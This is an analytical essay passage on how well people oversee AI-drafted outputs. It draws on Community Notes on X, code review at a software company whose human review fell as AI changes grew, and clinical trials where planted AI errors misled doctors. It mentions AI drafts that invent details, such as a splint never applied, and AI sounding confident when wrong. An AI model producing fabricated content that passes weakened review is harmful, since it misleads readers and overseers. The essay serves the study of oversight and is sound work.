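Professional fact-checkers are the obvious candidates to decide which notes count as errors. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (July 2026). All worked for organisations that meet the International Fact-Checking Network's standards, and those organisations operate in 41 countries.

The fact-checkers thought AI writers could help with drafting, summarising, finding existing fact-checks, and combining several contributors' points into one note. Their main worries were invented sources, bias, and models that misunderstand local politics and language. One warned of AI "sounding persuasive and confident even when inaccurate". They generally wanted AI to assist under clear human supervision, and many opposed letting it publish notes without oversight.

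X could reply that it already meets that condition, since people rate every note. But the interviews took place between May and September 2025, and the interviewers asked about AI writers as something that would arrive soon, so the answers are experienced people's expectations rather than judgments of the notes X now shows. Participants also had to use generative AI at work, which may have made them more open to it than their colleagues.

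The participants wanted volunteers to handle claims that are easy to check, such as an old picture presented as new or a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Professionals like themselves would take contested claims and those that could do serious harm. One participant called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and several thought partisan motives drive much of what users flag. Bozkurt and colleagues used these views to propose a system in which AI sorts the posts and contributors can pass difficult ones to a fact-checker, but they haven't tested it.

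Fact-checkers have a stake in this answer, because Meta has dropped its fact-checking partnerships in the United States in favour of community notes and the paper calls for platforms to fund fact-checkers' work. They may still be right about which claims volunteers handle badly, and the Los Angeles vote count supports them.

The serious objection to expert review is that the programme would lose its cross-party trust. Li and colleagues credit that trust to the community of raters and want to avoid recreating "top-down fact-checking". They cite a 2019 Pew survey in which Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to say that fact-checkers favour one side. If X let fact-checkers overrule raters, many conservatives would probably see the notes as biased too.

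Some evidence suggests that the trust is less fragile than this. Wack and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people found community notes more trustworthy than plain warning flags, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong and not because people trusted community fact-checkers more. Raters also accept professional fact-checkers' work when notes cite it. Borenstein and colleagues found links to fact-checkers in at least 5% of English-language notes, and in 7% of those rated helpful but only 1% of those rated not helpful. However, accepting a fact-checker as a source doesn't mean accepting one as a judge, and raters complained about these sources more often than about others.

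The objection is strongest against giving fact-checkers a vote or a veto. It is much weaker against having them audit a random sample of approved and rejected notes, publish the results, and supply the errors for planted notes, because raters would still decide what the public sees. X could choose auditors from organisations that conservatives and liberals each trust, have two of them judge every note separately, and publish the cases where they disagreed.

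## What does this case show about people overseeing AI outputs?

Software companies and hospitals now use much the same arrangement as X, in which a program drafts something and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Researchers have measured the person's decision in both places, in some respects better than anyone has on X.

### What carries over from note rating

The reviewer's position is the part of this case that applies best to other settings. A rater, a programmer checking a colleague's code and a doctor signing a drafted record all read a finished text that looks competent. Any evidence against it is usually somewhere else, such as in the cited article or the patient's chart, and looking for it takes much longer than approving the draft.

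The conditions around the reviewer differ a good deal:

| | Community Notes | Code review | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | About ten or more volunteers with opposed views | Usually one or a few colleagues | Usually one clinician |
| If nobody reviews | The note stays hidden | The change may go ahead anyway | The draft normally waits for a signature |
| Who answers for an error | Nobody by name | The author and their team | The clinician who signs |
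| How errors come to light | Someone checks the source | The program fails a test or breaks in use | A patient or another clinician notices |
| Whether outsiders can study the reviews | Yes | Mostly for open-source projects | Rarely |

X's rule of hiding notes by default matters most when machines produce more drafts than people can review, because the unreviewed notes stay hidden. A company that wants its software finished, however, has a reason to accept AI-written code that nobody has reviewed.

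Raters also get less feedback on their mistakes than the other reviewers do. A programmer who approves a faulty change may find out when the program crashes, but a rater who approves a false note learns only that others approved it too. The bridging algorithm needs reviewers who are divided in a lasting way, as left and right are on X, and three programmers on one team probably aren't.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

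*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. By April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-authored.

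Total changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and to have approved the extra changes with less care.

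Reviewers did not go easier on AI-authored code in particular. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. The comparison is only correlational, because the label may go to particular kinds of work. But it suggests that volume alone can reduce scrutiny, without anyone trusting machines too much. X's raters could know that a program wrote a note and still give it less time because there are so many more notes to rate.

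### What a flat rate can prove

Despite all this, the company's usual measures of quality stayed nearly the same. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The flat rate of faulty changes is some reassurance, since a collapse in quality would probably have shown up, but it doesn't show that review was still working. Suppose 8% of drafts contain a fault and reviewers catch half of them, so four faulty changes get through per 100 drafts. If the tools improve until only 5% of drafts contain a fault, but hurried reviewers catch just one in five, four per 100 still get through. The rate stays the same even though reviewers catch less than half the share of faults they did before.

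The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays constant. At four faults per 100 drafts, 40 get through in 1,000 drafts and 124 in 3,100. And code is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, so a company whose staff read less of their own code may revert less of it because they miss more problems. He, Agarwal and colleagues add that revert rates miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality but conclude that they can't rule out some harm.

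They also call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of changes that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. That rise could reflect vigilance, if reviewers turned away more bad work, or waste, if authors abandoned more of what they started.

### Does the pattern hold in other code?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to get feedback directly from a person. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote changes with AI help, open-source projects closed most of them without any explicit review. Those from contributors who were not established owners of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny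 than those from core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap across 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a minority of prolific contributors may account for most of it.

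*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This doesn't contradict Duma's result, because the analysis covers only code that somebody chose to review. People may be giving more attention to the code they review while leaving more code unreviewed.

Knowing that AI wrote something seems to change how much reviewers trust it more than how they check it. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they started with less trust in AI-authored changes, yet they described largely the same checks for AI-authored and human-authored ones. These are self-reports, but they resemble the results of the experiments in which AI labels lowered trust without helping people find errors.

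### Medicine, where the right answer is known

Experiments in medicine can plant an error and count who catches it, which nobody has yet done with notes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors from several institutions in Pakistan, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

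These doctors had the training that raters lack, and consulting the tool was optional. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it evidently didn't fully protect them from the tool's errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

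| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If every mistaken reader had adopted the wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists would have accepted right suggestions about 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, and the inexperienced ones would have accepted both equally often. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because some mistaken readers may have chosen a third answer. Experience helped, which is a point in favour of committed raters, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the product, and a real one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would presumably not stay in use for long. The study therefore shows that wrong suggestions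 can mislead trained people, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Human review seems to work better for clinical documents. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn consultations into written records, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Clinicians checking a record of their own consultation already know much of what it should contain, whereas Community Notes raters seldom know what the cited article says.

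*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that separates invented details from omissions. One draft said that staff had applied a splint and a dressing, which they had not. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. Six other drafts omitted something. When the same six doctors wrote notes on those patients without the tool, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety, which may be right. It also means that most of these doctors would have been unlikely to notice the omissions, because they wouldn't have included those details themselves.

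### People and AI deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means, roughly, that the average person with AI did better than 70% of people without it. In the 171 results where the researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. A 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that the combination did 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

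The 2024 figures hide a large difference between cases. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations beat the better party by 0.46 when the person was stronger and trailed it by 0.54 when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, so the overall loss was less certain than the headline suggested. The new analysis makes the loss look more certain, but results varied enormously between experiments, and few of them tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages and say this was not a formal test of reliability. A second AI from another company's model family agreed with the first, but both could make the same mistakes.

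X's raters can improve the published notes even if they know less than the models that draft them, provided their discrimination is above 1, because they only decide which finished notes to let through. The participants in most of these experiments used an AI's help to reach their own answer, and they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their results therefore don't show that raters make the notes worse when the models know more.

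In the earlier example, raters approve 10% of the 900 accurate drafts and 2% of the 100 inaccurate ones, so they hide most of the accurate drafts. If a draft counts as handled correctly when it is accurate and shown, or inaccurate and hidden, the raters handle 188 of the 1,000 drafts correctly.

| | Accurate notes shown | Inaccurate notes shown | Share of shown notes that are accurate | Drafts handled correctly |
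|---|---|---|---|---|
| X shows every draft | 900 | 100 | 90% | 900 |
| Raters decide | 90 | 2 | 98% | 188 |

The AI alone makes far more correct decisions, but the raters do better on the accuracy of the notes the public reads. How we judge human oversight therefore depends on how many accurate notes we would accept losing to stop one false note. That number may be very large for notes about drug doses and is probably small for notes about the origin of a meme.

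*AutoAnalysis* also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Li and colleagues had predicted a similar benefit for notes, calling the split between writing and rating a "synergistic division of labor". But the meta-analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the gains, and experiments in which people and machines split a task are fairly different from a crowd voting on a text.

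### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by name. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require human oversight of those systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. Note writing probably isn't in the high-risk category, but the Act is still the clearest statement by a legislature of what an overseer should be able to do.

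According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14(4)(b) requires providers of such systems to deliver them in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A provider could meet this duty with a warning and a training session, because the clause concerns awareness and sets no number of errors that overseers must catch.

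The Pakistani trial suggests that this is a weak standard, because its doctors had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice. X's purple label does a similar job, but nobody has shown that it helps raters find errors.

Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names, which the article describes as surprising because overseers are likely to have others. In the dispute over the Los Angeles vote count, for example, raters approved none of the accurate notes, including those by AI writers, so the problem was not that they relied too much on AI. Some radiologists also make too little use of AI output, though for different reasons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because they gave the predictions too little weight. Overseers trained only to avoid relying too much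 on AI might make this mistake more often.

### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Before language models were in wide use, Ben Green made a more basic criticism of human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The paper studied rules that let public bodies use algorithms, which have already produced numerous injustices, as long as a person oversees the decisions. Legislators treat that person as the safeguard that makes the algorithm acceptable. Green argues that if people can't do the job, the rule is worse than useless because it reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without preventing the harm.

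Parts of the note case fit this well. When X introduced AI writers, it promised that humans were still in charge, and Miller and colleagues describe AI-written notes as "remaining subject to human authority". Readers who hear this have less reason to ask how accurate the drafts are, or why nobody seems to have audited them. The software company shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It measured success by merged changes, which reflected the speed-up but not the fact that people had stopped reviewing a third of the code.

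A defender of oversight rules could answer that imperfect reviewers still stop some errors. Five of six doctors removed the mention of a splint that nobody had applied, and X's raters voted down the note that called Trump a private citizen. Abolishing the requirement for human review would let such errors through, and it's hard to see why officials would then examine the algorithm more closely. On this view, the mistake is treating the presence of a reviewer as proof that review works, and whoever runs the system should have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

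I think this reply is right but limited, and accepting it means accepting most of what Green wanted. He proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves its use. The remaining disagreement is about what to do while that evidence is missing. When the risk is a false note on a celebrity rumour, it seems reasonable to carry on while gathering evidence. When an algorithm can cut off someone's benefits, requiring evidence first is safer, because the person harmed can't ignore the decision.

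X publishes the ratings, so outsiders could do the measuring without its permission, which also helps the defender distinguish Notes from Green's cases. The data behind the software study are proprietary, and most public bodies don't release a record of each time an official agreed with a computer.

### Do approval rates show that oversight works?

Like the arithmetic on notes, the evidence from other fields suggests that an approval rate alone is a very poor measure of oversight. A health system in New York gave 75 professionals AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that they used 19.4% of the drafts, and that refining the instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The new drafts may have been more accurate, or only closer to the way doctors like to write. The system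 drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low rate isn't a sign of strictness either.

In Li and Bakker's field test on X, the AI writer's approval rate was lower than the overall human rate but higher than the rates of 84.7% of individual human writers, presumably because a minority of them write most of the notes that succeed. The AI therefore looks worse or better than people depending on the comparison, and neither comparison involves checking any notes.

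Approval rates can still point to a problem. If raters approved 95% of everything, or if their approvals rose sharply while each rater was handling twice as many notes, there would be good reason to worry. But an ordinary-looking rate can't rule out a failure. To do that, someone has to know which drafts were wrong, as the researchers did in the mammogram experiment.

### Does disagreement protect against error?

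Reviewers with opposed views should be good at stopping errors that favour one side, but much less useful against errors that nobody is looking for. The first point has some support on X, where none of the notes defending the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count got through, though some might have under the old majority rule.

One of Wu and colleagues' health notes is evidence against the idea that raters with opposing views will catch poor sourcing. Raters approved the note, about the American Heart Association, even though its link was irrelevant. Vaccines divide people in the United States, so anyone who disliked the note had reason to open the link and complain. Raters may have checked the note's conclusion, which was sound, but not its evidence.

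The best evidence for the second half comes from medicine. The six emergency doctors mostly left out the same details as the AI, so adding more doctors like them would not have restored those details. On X, the claim is still an inference, because nobody has collected false notes that raters approved and sorted them by whether the error helped a political side. The swapped percentages in the Uttar Pradesh example are hypothetical.

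People don't have to disagree with one another to catch an error. Those doctors weren't in dispute, yet nearly all of them caught the invented splint, probably because it conflicted with the rest of the patient's record. Opposing views give people one reason to check the evidence, but other reasons would work too.

A hospital or a software team can't easily recruit reviewers from the political left and right, but it can ask reviewers to look for different things. In a made-up example, a drafted discharge note contains either a wrong dose or a wrong follow-up date, and two doctors who read the whole note each have a 20% chance of noticing the error. If they work independently, there is a 36% chance that at least one notices it. If a pharmacist checks only doses and a nurse checks only dates, and each catches 60% of the errors in their part, together they catch 60% of all the errors. But the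 specialists would miss any error outside doses and dates.
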